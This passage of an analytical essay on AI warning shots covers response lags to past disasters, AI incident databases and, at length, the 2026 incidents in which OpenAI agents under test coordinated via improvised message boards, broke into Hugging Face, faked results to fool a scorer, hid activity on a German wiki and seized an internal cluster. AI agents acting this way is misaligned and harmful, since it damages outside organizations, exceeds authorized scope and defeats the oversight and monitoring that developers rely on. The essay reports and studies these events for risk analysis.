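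Abraham, Kavner and Moon reach a similar conclusion with a 2025 RAND model. As Tan describes it, cooperation can be stable when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. He replies that their model applies before the race begins, whereas in his the race is already under way and each side assumes its rival will accelerate. The two models therefore differ mainly in whether rivals can still reassure each other.

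Reliable inspection would help them do so, and Tan thinks it would calm the race while neither side is close to deploying. Near the end it could intensify the race, because a country that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own. An AI failure that reveals how capable a rival's system has become might cause the same rush. Warnings are therefore more likely to produce restraint if they come before anyone is close to winning.

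The cancellation is exact only if both sides suffer equally, which is plausible for extinction but not for smaller disasters. A company whose AI causes a financial crash will probably lose more customers and face more lawsuits than its competitors, so it has a private reason to be careful. Tan acknowledges that exposure may differ but leaves the question to later work. He also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. If the follower could keep a quarter of the value, the threshold in the example would double to 25.

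His model shows why a frightening event may not slow a race between rivals that no higher authority can regulate. Within one country, a legislature can impose the same rule on all companies at once, so that none falls behind by complying. Whether a warning works then depends on how quickly the legislature acts.

### How long responses have taken

Other industries offer a rough guide to the response lag.

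| Warning | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects; its maker withdrew it in West Germany in November 1961 | US law requiring proof that new drugs work, October 1962 | About 10 months |
| Three Mile Island reactor accident, March 1979 | US rule on emergency planning around reactors, November 1980 | 19 months |
| Chernobyl reactor explosion, April 1986 | Treaty requiring countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect others, October 1986 | 6 months |
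| Chernobyl | Treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants, October 1996 | 126 months |
| SARS outbreak, global alert in March 2003 | Revised international rules on reporting outbreaks, June 2007 | 51 months |
| COVID-19, international emergency in January 2020 | Further revision of those rules, September 2025 | 68 months |

The lag between a warning and the response doesn't depend on how many people die. Three Mile Island killed nobody directly, whereas COVID-19 caused roughly 15 to 35 million extra deaths. Governments and companies responded quickly to the disease and had vaccines within a year. They have done much less to prevent the next pandemic, though they could stockpile protective equipment, monitor wastewater and clean the air in public buildings. The World Health Assembly adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but left a disputed annex on sharing pathogen samples for later negotiation.

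The quickest measures often addressed something other than the cause. The 1986 treaty responded to Soviet silence in the first days after Chernobyl and did nothing about the reactor's design. Thalidomide harmed unborn children, but the main change in the 1962 law was to require companies to prove their drugs were effective. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, largely about prices, and his bill was in trouble until newspapers reported how narrowly the United States had avoided thalidomide. Under a strict definition of the response lag, which counts only measures that address the cause, some of the short lags in the table would be longer.

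The length of the lag also depends on the starting date. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and was not seriously damaged. An engineer at the reactor's designer urged the company to warn other operators, but the warning had not reached Three Mile Island when much the same thing happened there 18 months later. Counting from Davis-Besse, the lag to the emergency planning rule was 37 months.

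These cases are also a biased sample, because people remember disasters that led to laws. Near misses that nobody acted on, as at Davis-Besse, become famous only if something worse follows. Responses to warnings are therefore probably worse overall than the table suggests.

### What separates the quick responses from the slow ones

Political scientists call such cases focusing events. Thomas Birkland, who developed much of this research, describes them as sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or suggest greater harm to come. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public and officials learn of the event at about the same time. Chernobyl fits this description better than COVID-19, which lasted for years and affected everyone, so there was no single failure to investigate or industry to regulate.

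A focusing event draws attention to a problem but doesn't supply a policy. John Kingdon, another political scientist, argued that policy changes when a recognized problem, a workable solution and a favorable political mood come together. In the quick cases, the solution usually already existed. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on reporting accidents in 1985, and governments turned similar ideas into a treaty a year later. After the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress passed an oil pollution law within 17 months, but it had been debating such bills since the 1970s.

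Organized experts also make a difference. Birkland found that American earthquakes tended to advance policies for reducing future damage, because seismologists and engineers were already pressing for them. No comparable group was pressing for such policies before hurricanes, and Congress mostly responded to hurricanes with relief money. When a disaster strikes an industry with strong supporters and opponents, such as nuclear power, each side may use it to argue for the position it already held.

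How much a measure restricts those who must agree to it may matter as much as either of these. Under the 1986 treaty, governments agreed to share information but could still build whatever reactors they liked. A treaty on how they should run those reactors took ten years, and it relied mostly on countries reviewing one another's reports. Chernobyl suggests that governments can respond within six months, but only with measures that don't limit competition. By Tan's reasoning, such measures would not stop a race to deploy AGI.

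AI failures have some advantages as focusing events. A few well-known companies build the leading systems, so once people know that AI caused a failure, they also know whom to regulate, and researchers and advocates have been drafting rules for years. The main disadvantage is that the public and officials may not learn of a failure at the same time. A company that finds one internally can investigate it for weeks, decide how to describe it, and announce it together with a fix.

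If decisive capabilities are three years away, a measure with a six-month lag can respond in time to any warning in the next 30 months, and one with a 19-month lag only to warnings in the next 17 months. An international treaty that took as long as the revisions after SARS or COVID-19 would come too late even if the warning came today. If decisive capabilities were five years away, a treaty as slow as the COVID-19 revisions would still come too late, and one as slow as the SARS revisions would be in time only if the warning came within the first nine months. Governments that want binding international limits on a short timeline would have to negotiate most of the text before the event that persuades them to sign it.

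## Whether failures accumulate with years, with use or with capability

The case for longer timelines depends on failures accumulating over years of use, while the case for smooth scaling depends on failures arising with new generations of AI systems. A simple counting model, with figures invented for illustration, shows how much the source of failures matters, and why the response lag matters even when the number of failures is the same.

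### A counting model

Suppose five more generations of AI systems will appear before decisive capabilities arrive, whether that takes 2 years or 10. Each generation brings 4 new failures, which researchers and early users find soon after it appears. Ordinary use brings another 6 a year, mostly rare faults and harms that build up slowly. Over *T* years, people then see 5 × 4 + 6 × *T* failures, or 32 in 2 years and 80 in 10. If ordinary use added no new failures, they would see 20 on either timeline.

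If failures occur at an even rate over the *T* years before transformative AI and a response takes *L* years, the share of failures that occur early enough for a response is 1 − *L*/*T*.

| | 2-year timeline | 10-year timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Failures from new generations and from use | 32 | 80 |
| Failures from new generations only | 20 | 20 |
| Share in time with an 18-month lag | 25% (8 of 32, or 5 of 20) | 85% (68 of 80, or 17 of 20) |
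| Share in time with a 3-month lag | 87.5% (28 of 32) | 97.5% (78 of 80) |

Two timelines with the same number of failures therefore may not give people the same chance to act on them. If only new generations produce failures, the smooth-scaling position is right that both timelines show 20. With an 18-month lag, however, people can act on 5 of them on the short timeline and 17 on the long one. With a 3-month lag the two timelines barely differ, but four of the six legal responses to earlier disasters described above took longer than 18 months.

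Faster adoption doesn't remove the difference between the two timelines. If AI spreads so quickly on the short timeline that use produces 30 failures a year instead of 6, both timelines have 80 failures in total. With the 18-month lag, only 20 come in time on the short timeline, compared with 68 on the long one.

### What the model leaves out

The model's biggest omission is that it treats all failures as equally informative. Later failures come from more capable systems and may teach people more about the danger from transformative AI. If the five generations are equally spaced, each lasts about 5 months on the short timeline and 2 years on the long one. With an 18-month lag, people on the short timeline can act in time only on failures from the first generation and the first quarter of the second, while people on the long timeline can act on failures from the first four generations and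 the first quarter of the fifth.

Suppose that a failure in the second generation is twice as informative as one in the first, and so on up to five times as informative in the fifth. With the 18-month lag, 10% of the lessons come in time on the short timeline and 75% on the long one. With the 3-month lag, the shares are 79% and 96%. Giving late failures more weight makes the short timeline look worse, because its late failures leave the least time to respond.

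A frightening late failure may shorten the lag, since officials and companies can move much faster when they are alarmed. If those who expect a treacherous turn are right, the last generation would also produce less than its share of warnings.

Failures may also come at an uneven pace. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI mishaps, rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. If failures in the model grew at that rate, most would come late. With an 18-month lag, the share in time would fall to 18% on the short timeline and 54% on the long one, or about 6 of 32 and 43 of 80. The long timeline would still have more failures in time, but many of its 80 would come too close to the deadline.

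The lag may also grow with the number of reports. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) starts from the premise that reports of AI risks will probably exceed what supervisors can investigate. If supervisors in the counting model could handle 10 failures a year, they would handle at most 20 of the 32 on the short timeline. On the long timeline, with 8 failures a year, they could handle all 80.

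Cebrian and colleagues simulated how supervisors choose which reports to investigate when there are too many for the staff to handle. An average of 25 reports a month came from ordinary users, 12 from organized public testing and 5 from experts. Each report was assigned the resources needed to investigate it, a possible amount of damage and a score for how easily people could run into the problem. The simulated supervisors took reports in order of arrival, at random, by priority, or by priority balanced across different kinds of risk.

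Both priority methods dealt better with high-impact risks, especially those that experts had found. But they could neglect problems that the wider public reported, and people whose reports go unanswered may stop sending them. The result depends partly on the researchers' assumption that experts report rarer and much more damaging problems. Even so, a supervisor who is short of time would probably drop many of the small failures that are supposed to give early warning.

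### What the incident databases count

The model has two sources of failures, and real counts could in principle show which is larger. The best-known counts come from two databases, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares. The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, records cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, and human editors review each submission. Its annual count stayed below 100 until 2022, then reached 233 in 2024 and rose 55% to 362 in 2025.

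Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the database's editors keep updating these totals for past years. Another count for 2025, which TechRound (2026) took from the news site Cybernews, gives 346.

The database has grown quickly in 2026 too. Atherton's winter roundup lists 108 records added from November to January, and Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 109 from February to April and 148 from May to July. The total of 365 in nine months slightly exceeds Stanford's count for the whole of 2025. But these counts go by the date editors added each record, and the events themselves may be years old.

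After reports of faked election videos in Kosovo, Atherton, who does much of the research, searched the country's press and worked backward. In the spring he ran similar searches of Balkan news sources. He warns readers not to treat the resulting clusters of records as measures of how often such incidents happen. Stanford HAI adds that the database favors English-language media and highly visible cases, so Atherton's searches improve the record but make its growth harder to interpret.

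Years matter in one way, because some failures become known only after a court case or an investigation, however many people use the system. More than 40 of the 148 records from May to July concern events before 2026, including a wrongful arrest in 2021 that police allegedly based on facial recognition. The delay in learning of failures adds to the response lag. In the model, if outsiders took 6 months to learn of each failure and then 18 months to respond, none of the failures on the 2-year timeline would lead to a response in time, compared with 64 of the 80 on the 10-year timeline.

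The second database is broader. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects AI incidents from news around the world. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor draws on a service that processes over 150,000 articles a day. Language models sort about 1,000 AI-related news events a day into incidents, in which AI led to actual harm; hazards, in which it plausibly could; and everything else. Stanford HAI reports that monthly incidents peaked at 435 in January 2026 and averaged 326 over six months.

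### Failures and attention

A press-based count is the number of failures multiplied by the share that journalists report and a database records. If 1,000 failures happen every year and 10% are reported and recorded, the count is 100. If interest in AI then doubles press coverage, the count rises to 200 even though the systems have not changed. But once a kind of failure becomes routine, editors stop treating it as news, and the count may level off while failures continue to increase, which readers could mistake for improved safety.

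Whether a failure becomes news depends on more than its seriousness. The AI Incident Database has acknowledged that news outlets have political biases and conflicts of interest, and consider what their readers want. A funny failure by a famous company's chatbot may get more coverage than a damaging failure in a factory.

Attention to AI can directly raise the OECD's count, because a warning about AI may count as a hazard. In an early December 2026 copy of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, nine of the 17 newest entries were hazards, and seven of those nine recorded warnings. Elon Musk had said that AI could drive humanity extinct, and the Danish central bank had warned of cyberattacks and market risks, but neither was a failure of an AI system. If a serious incident leads many officials to make speeches about AI, the number of hazards will go up even if no other system fails.

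Long-running stories create a smaller distortion. The OECD's system adds articles to an event for four days, and its methodology page says that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A scandal that stays in the news for months may therefore count as several events.

Comparing incidents with all news about AI helps account for changes in media attention. The OECD says that incidents have recently received more media attention but have fallen as a share of AI news. This suggests that some of the rise in the raw count of incidents reflects growing news coverage of AI in general. The falling share doesn't show that AI became safer, because it also falls when newspapers publish more stories about investments and product launches.

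### Checking a forecast

Researchers have used incident counts to make forecasts, and enough time has passed to check one. Cebrian and colleagues used the OECD's monthly counts of incidents and hazards from January 2018 to October 2024. The counts averaged about 20 in 2018, exceeded 500 by late 2023 and peaked at 844 in early 2024. They projected the counts forward with exponential smoothing, a method that extends recent levels and trends.

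They described three scenarios for the monthly count. If AI spreads unchecked, the count could pass 2,500 by 2030. If regulation slows growth to a moderate pace, it reaches about 1,000. With strong oversight, it declines after 2025 and may fall below its 2024 level by 2030.

The peak of 435 in the 2026 figures is about half the 844 of early 2024, but the drop may reflect a change of method rather than the last scenario. In November 2024, just after the forecasters' data ends, the OECD replaced older machine-learning techniques with language models and began to reclassify past events in the same way. If Stanford's figure covers the same kinds of entries and January 2026 really is the highest month in the new series, the reclassification must have cut the 2024 peak by nearly half or more, a change as large as the trends the forecast tried to predict.

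The total number of entries gives another estimate. An OECD copy from mid-November 2026 lists about 19,011 incidents and hazards, and one from 20 days later lists about 19,565. The difference of 554 is equivalent to about 830 a month, though it may include older events that the OECD added late. The methodology page gives two inconsistent rates, about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and about 30 in another, or roughly 300 and 900 a month.

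In the worst scenario, the monthly count grows steadily from 500 in late 2023 to 2,500 in 2030, reaching about 1,050 in late 2026. In the middle scenario, it grows steadily to 1,000 in 2030 and reaches about 700 in late 2026. The actual rate of about 830 lies between the two, so we cannot yet distinguish these scenarios. The evidence against the declining scenario is somewhat clearer, because January 2026 set a record within the newer series and the pace at the end of the year was probably higher.

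The forecasters were more accurate about the kind of failure. They expected incidents involving robustness and digital security to grow fastest, and seven of the 17 newest entries in the December copy concerned cyberattacks or the risk of them. That sample is tiny and covers only a few days, but it fits their forecast.

### Growth in use and in capability

Use has grown much faster than the number of recorded incidents. Generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, according to ComplexDiscovery's summary of the Stanford report. Over roughly the same period, the annual count in the AI Incident Database rose about fourfold. If recorded failures had grown in proportion to users, the count would have risen far more, since hardly anyone used generative AI at the start.

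The gap has several possible explanations. AI may have become more reliable per use, or reporters may have ignored repeated failures. Many records also concern systems that were common before generative AI, such as facial recognition. And the share of people who use a product is a poor measure of how much they use it, since a person who asks one question a month counts the same as one who runs an AI agent all day.

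ComplexDiscovery reports that 88% of surveyed firms already use AI. If all the rest adopted it, the number of firms using AI would grow by only 14%, whereas recorded incidents grew by 55% in a single year. Further growth in failures from use would have to come mostly from firms using AI more heavily or giving it riskier work.

Capability has grown more steadily. Ordinary progress in computing power and algorithms adds 16 to 18 points a year to Epoch's index, according to the calculation in the section on smooth scaling. The index has no natural zero, so its percentage growth can't be meaningfully compared with the growth in incidents. Researchers can instead test whether each additional point goes with a certain percentage rise in incidents.

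Steady progress makes it almost impossible to tell from yearly totals whether failures accumulate with years or with capability. If capability rises by about the same number of points every year, a capability score adds little information beyond the date. Suppose incidents grow by 50% a year and capability by 15 points. The record then fits two claims equally well: that each year adds 50% to incidents, and that each point of capability adds 2.7%. These claims have very different consequences if people reach decisive capabilities sooner. The table assumes, for illustration, that those capabilities are 75 points away.

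| What drives recorded failures | Yearly rate at the end of a 2-year timeline | Yearly rate at the end of a 10-year timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Years: 50% more with each year | 2.25 times today's | About 58 times today's |
| Capability: 2.7% more with each point | About 7.6 times today's | About 7.6 times today's |
| Use: in proportion to how much people use AI | Depends on how fast use spreads | Depends on how fast use spreads |

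The first row favors the case for longer timelines, and the second favors the case for smooth scaling. We can't tell from the existing totals which is right, because the AI Incident Database has only a few years of rapid growth, during which use, capability and press interest all increased together over time.

### What the types of failure reveal

The kinds of failure in the record are more informative than the totals. The MIT AI Risk Repository classifies the database's incidents by cause and type of risk. The share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose each year. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents.

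This pattern fits the idea that capability determines which failures can happen. Nobody could run a scam on cloned voices until software could clone voices well. The editors noticed that failures by AI agents with permission to act inside other computer systems increased in early 2026. Some of these agents deleted databases or years of files, which a text-only chatbot could not have done, however many people used it. Capability and permission are hard to separate here, since people grant agents more access as the agents become more useful.

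Better capability also removes some failures, such as those caused by a system not understanding its task. The total can therefore rise, fall or stay level as systems improve, depending on whether new abilities create more failures than they prevent. The counting model uses a fixed 4 failures per generation, so it doesn't show old failures being replaced by new ones.

The incident record is a poor guide to the failures that would warn of a treacherous turn. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classes 51% of reported incidents as intentionally caused, and only 2% as happening before a system's deployment. TechRound reported that 179 of the 346 cases from 2025 were deepfakes. When someone uses AI to impersonate a celebrity, we learn that people can misuse the system, but almost nothing about the system's own aims.

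In Atherton's grouping for May to July 2026, 11 of the 148 new records concern agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and some of these involve deliberate attacks by people. The comparable groups for February to April contained 12 of 109 records. The most relevant category did not grow, although the total rose by more than a third. This is weak evidence about the trend, because several agent incidents from late July missed the cutoff and the editors changed their groupings between batches.

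The 2% figure is one sign of a larger gap. Many of the failures that each generation brings appear in a developer's tests before release, and a press-based database records few of these. It mostly covers failures from use, the model's second source. Testing the smooth-scaling argument would require adding the failures that companies report in their own safety documents, but companies differ in which problems they look for and how much they publish.

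### Data that could separate the causes

To separate use from capability, researchers need the number of failures and the amount of use for the same system. WildChat, a dataset used by Cebrian and colleagues, comes close. It contains over a million conversations with ChatGPT, and more than 150,000 of them include content identified as toxic, nearly eight times the number of entries in the OECD's monitor. Much of the toxic content may come from users, so not all of these conversations can be counted as failures. But researchers can calculate a rate from this kind of dataset, which they can't do from newspaper stories.

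With such records from several models, researchers could compare failures per million conversations in an old model and a new one during the same month. Public interest in AI would be the same for both, so a difference would more likely come from the models, provided people used them for similar work. Researchers could also follow a single model for several years. If new kinds of failure kept appearing, that would support the view that use and time matter. If they stopped appearing after a few months, further years with that model would add little. The companies hold most of the conversations, so they would have to share the data or publish the rates.

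A failure count can drop as a technology gets older if the developer responds. Cebrian and colleagues examined over 1,400 jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a model's safeguards, from online communities between December 2022 and December 2023. In June 2023 OpenAI updated ChatGPT so that these prompts were less likely to work, and the number of prompts then fell. However, the researchers' estimate of what would have happened without the update is a projection, and some people may have moved to private groups or other models.

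The most direct test would be a period in which capability stalled but people kept using AI. Forethought considers a brief "AI winter" possible in its scenario for 2035. If new kinds of failure kept appearing at the same rate during a stall, rising capability could not be the cause. If they stopped appearing within a year or so, that would strongly support the smooth-scaling argument, since people would have learned little from extra years at a fixed level of capability.

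Whichever source proves larger, there is still a delay in responding to failures. Editors at the AI Incident Database argued in August 2026 that incident data becomes more valuable when people use it to prevent failures from recurring. The proportion of failures that recur after the developer has had time to fix them would therefore be a better measure of learning than the annual total, but neither database includes it in its headline figures.

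## What the agent incidents of 2026 revealed

Few entries in the incident databases are evidence about an AI system's own aims. Several such cases came to light in the summer of 2026, and the largest was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Two detailed accounts of it appeared on August 26, a technical report from OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which gives the findings of three outside researchers. Two of the researchers came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one came from Redwood Research, which studies how to control systems that may be misaligned.

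### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well AI systems can break into software. In each task, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Each agent was to work alone, without open access to the internet. OpenAI had left off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the most its models could do.

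Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym estimates that the specified flaw cannot be used to get the flag in 30–40% of the programs, and OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. Some agents had budgets large enough to keep trying for days. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

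On the evening of July 8, an agent that had judged its task impossible left a request for help in a software service the agents shared. Other agents found it, and three hours later 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But some had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they obtained the flag. Most of what the agents did next was meant to fool this check, which OpenAI's version did not have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the effort did not improve their scores.

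The agents organized themselves quickly. One took over the notes of the agent that had started the message board, then began handing out work. While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments, and 9 of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that originated with it. Agents claimed ownership of shared files and agreed on signals for "wait" and "stop". Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, because the results would help the rest. Others recruited volunteers by pressing agents that had little budget left.

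The coordination often broke down. Agents overwrote each other's work, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan before going ahead.

The agents turned to Hugging Face to look for records of earlier test runs, which might show how the scorer worked. On July 10 one of them found login credentials that the platform's users had left exposed online. Agents got into the company's systems the next day, and over 90% of the 533 already established on the message board soon joined in. They ran code on 41 production servers, collected internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

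Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. Other agents then moved through OpenAI's own network, and on July 19 they gained administrator control of a research cluster. This set off the alert that led OpenAI to investigate.

### What the agents wrote about scope and motive

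The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognized the attack as outside their task. In the transcripts it checked for this, METR found no agent that concluded breaking into Hugging Face was an intended part of the test. One agent noted that the user had authorized only the target server. Another acknowledged that it was going beyond the intended scope and added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

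METR concluded that ethical doubts very rarely limited what the agents did, though some agents held back. A few refused to take part because they judged the activity malicious or unethical. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher to ask for data access, and the agent that proposed it complied. OpenAI describes one that paused over whether it should run code on Hugging Face's systems, then resumed when a peer posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. METR's search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did.

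METR had an AI model sort the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Obtain credentials or infrastructure of general use | 66 |
| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
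| Carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Help peers or strengthen the group | 21 |

About 60 of the 100 were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 to find solutions or records. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and were just looking for something worth sharing.

At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and at least 96 transcripts contain faked results. The alterations that METR noticed were all small tests. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer and made no attempt to disguise their reasoning. METR found little planning to deceive people, although agents described malicious changes at Hugging Face in harmless-sounding terms and often discussed how to get past automated security checks.

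The figures make these findings look more certain than they are. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of them. It made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and METR cannot rule out that it misled the investigators. They spent six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model themselves. OpenAI set the dates and could remove non-public information from the published text. METR also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of its drafting decisions.

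### Signs that OpenAI missed

The behavior had begun two months earlier. On May 12, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking other agents to upload it. Others began leaving notes too. By May 26 agents had reached the internet without permission, partly by using what they had learned from each other, and around that time an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent doing both.

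On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' traffic knocked out the shared service, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They fixed the flaw they had found and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. Testing resumed on July 7, and by July 8 the agents had a new message board.

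Carlsmith warned that developers may correct the behavior they saw without fixing its cause, which is roughly what happened here. OpenAI later found that agents had earned rewards in training by cheating and by tampering with systems they were not supposed to touch. Researchers call this reward hacking, where a system finds an unintended way to score well and training then reinforces it. Such probing had become more frequent over one of the training runs that produced the main model, and rebuilding a server could not undo the effects of that training.

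The failure also resembles Davis-Besse, where a warning about a reactor fault did not reach the operators who needed it. A team at OpenAI had seen the messages between agents in May, but the company admits that the leaders handling the July outage, who worked elsewhere in the company, did not grasp their significance. The nuclear industry had 18 months between the two accidents, and OpenAI had about six weeks between the May sighting and the break-in. Lack of time was not the main problem in either case. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring of written reasoning, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

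### The other incidents

While some agents were leaving each other notes inside OpenAI, others were doing much the same on the open web. According to Willison, a software developer who reconstructed the dates, they first posted on DseWiki, a dormant German wiki for programmers, on May 24. A moderator mistook the posts for spam and removed them on June 2. In the week after June 16, the agents made about 13,000 edits. The moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so the agents made backup copies with names at the end of the alphabet.

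Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Satter made the story public on September 4 in *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Outside researchers, including the head of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, had found the wiki in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorized agents. Messages on the wiki described ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and conceal what the agents were doing. About half of the authors used names that suggested a link to OpenAI, and much of the traffic came from a Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses.

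Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI officials had known of the incident for weeks. Four people told Reuters that attempts to widen the company's investigation had met internal resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, and said the wiki did not belong in a report on the Hugging Face attack because it had nothing to do with Hugging Face. Within a week of the story, Fortune (2026) reported that agents had reached a dozen more websites.

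Models from companies other than OpenAI were also involved. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. METR notes that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. It also cites an incident report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, on unsanctioned behavior during the institute's own cybersecurity tests.

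### When the public learned

| What happened | Began | Public learned | Delay | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models enter three organizations | April | July 30 | 3 to 4 months | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's agents exchange messages during training | May 12 | August 5 | 85 days | OpenAI, at a security conference |
| Agents take over the German wiki | May 24 | September 4 | 103 days | Outside researchers, through Reuters |
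| Agents gain control of a shared service at OpenAI | June 26 | August 5 at the latest | 40 days at most | OpenAI |
| Agents enter Hugging Face | July 11 | July 16 (the attack); July 21 (OpenAI's part in it) | 5 and 10 days | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Agents gain control of an OpenAI research cluster | July 19 | August 5 at the latest | 17 days at most | OpenAI |

The public learned of the Hugging Face attack quickly because the victim was a separate company with its own records and a reason to disclose it. Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI then asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. The two companies made the connection on July 20, when OpenAI found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced during its response. OpenAI (2026) made its first disclosure the next day.

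No outside organization was in a position to report the incidents inside OpenAI's own systems, so the public learned of them from the company, which described them only after the attack on Hugging Face forced an investigation. A developer that contained its agents slightly better might never have had to disclose such incidents.

The wiki incident was different because anyone with a browser could have read the messages from the start. The moderator took them for spam, and nobody outside OpenAI attributed them to AI agents for about three months. Recognizing them took people who knew what AI agents sound like when they are working on a test.

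These delays are probably shorter than the true average, because the table can include only incidents that have become public. A delay of 103 days is still shorter than the 19 months that American regulators took to require emergency planning after Three Mile Island, but it is long compared with the pace of AI development. In the earlier counting model, a generation of systems on a two-year timeline lasts about five months, so a delay like the wiki's would last two-thirds of a generation. OpenAI had already unveiled Astra, its next major model, by the time Reuters published its story.

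### Where the incidents fall on the ladder of severity

| Standard | Incidents that meet it |
|---|---|
| A laboratory result that alarms researchers | All of them |
| Harm outside the laboratory | Hugging Face, the organizations Anthropic's models entered and, in a minor way, the German wiki |
| Deaths or large financial losses | None, on published evidence |
| A failed attempt to take over | None, though OpenAI's research cluster comes closest in form |

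Hubinger's standard requires a deployed system. The agents at Hugging Face caused real damage but only partly meet that standard, because their developer was testing them and had not released them as a product. They fit the looser definition of a public display of misalignment much better. They also match the category that Hubinger's critic called moderate and comparable to a crime, since a person who did what they did would probably face prosecution. The critic gave that category a 90% chance.

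The research cluster is harder to classify. It resembles AISafety.info's data center example, since the agents gained control of a group of OpenAI's computers and people stopped them before they did much with it. But nothing published suggests that they took control for any purpose beyond their tests. The transcripts matter so much because an event that looks like the most serious kind of incident can be much less alarming once people know the agents' aim.

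### Loss of control or a badly run test

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and believes today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. One of the METR report's investigators goes further in a personal essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling the attack a major warning shot that might be the last one people get. Maurice Chiodo of Cambridge University, who read some of the wiki messages, told Reuters that the greatest threat may come from large groups of half-intelligent systems working together rather than from a single superintelligence.

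Skeptics see a more ordinary event, in which agents were given a badly designed goal in a poorly secured test and then described by a company that may benefit when its products sound formidable. A reader of the METR investigator's essay suggested that the system was just trying hard to finish its task, and that communicating and hiding information helped it do so. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously. OpenAI's technical report also allows for this view, describing the attack as an outlier that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents.

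The evidence on goals mostly supports the skeptics. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the 198 that no model had solved, and nearly all the agents in METR's sample wanted information about the scorer. METR found no hidden plan to gain power for its own sake. But many agents worked on tools and access that did nothing for them and might help the group, and some knowingly gave up their own chance of passing. Fortune's account in July suggested that the models may not have regarded their actions as cheating, but METR's reading of the transcripts contradicts this. Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its servers but not what they wrote beforehand.

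Poor containment was also a large part of the cause, though it explains how the agents were able to do harm better than why they tried. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, the tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. The wiki is evidence against the idea that everything came from a test that asked models to hack. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that it suggests such behavior may not be confined to cybersecurity testing. The wiki and the messages during training in May also make the word "outlier" hard to defend. Researchers at OpenAI told METR that the models involved had shown a general tendency to set up unauthorized message boards since at least May.

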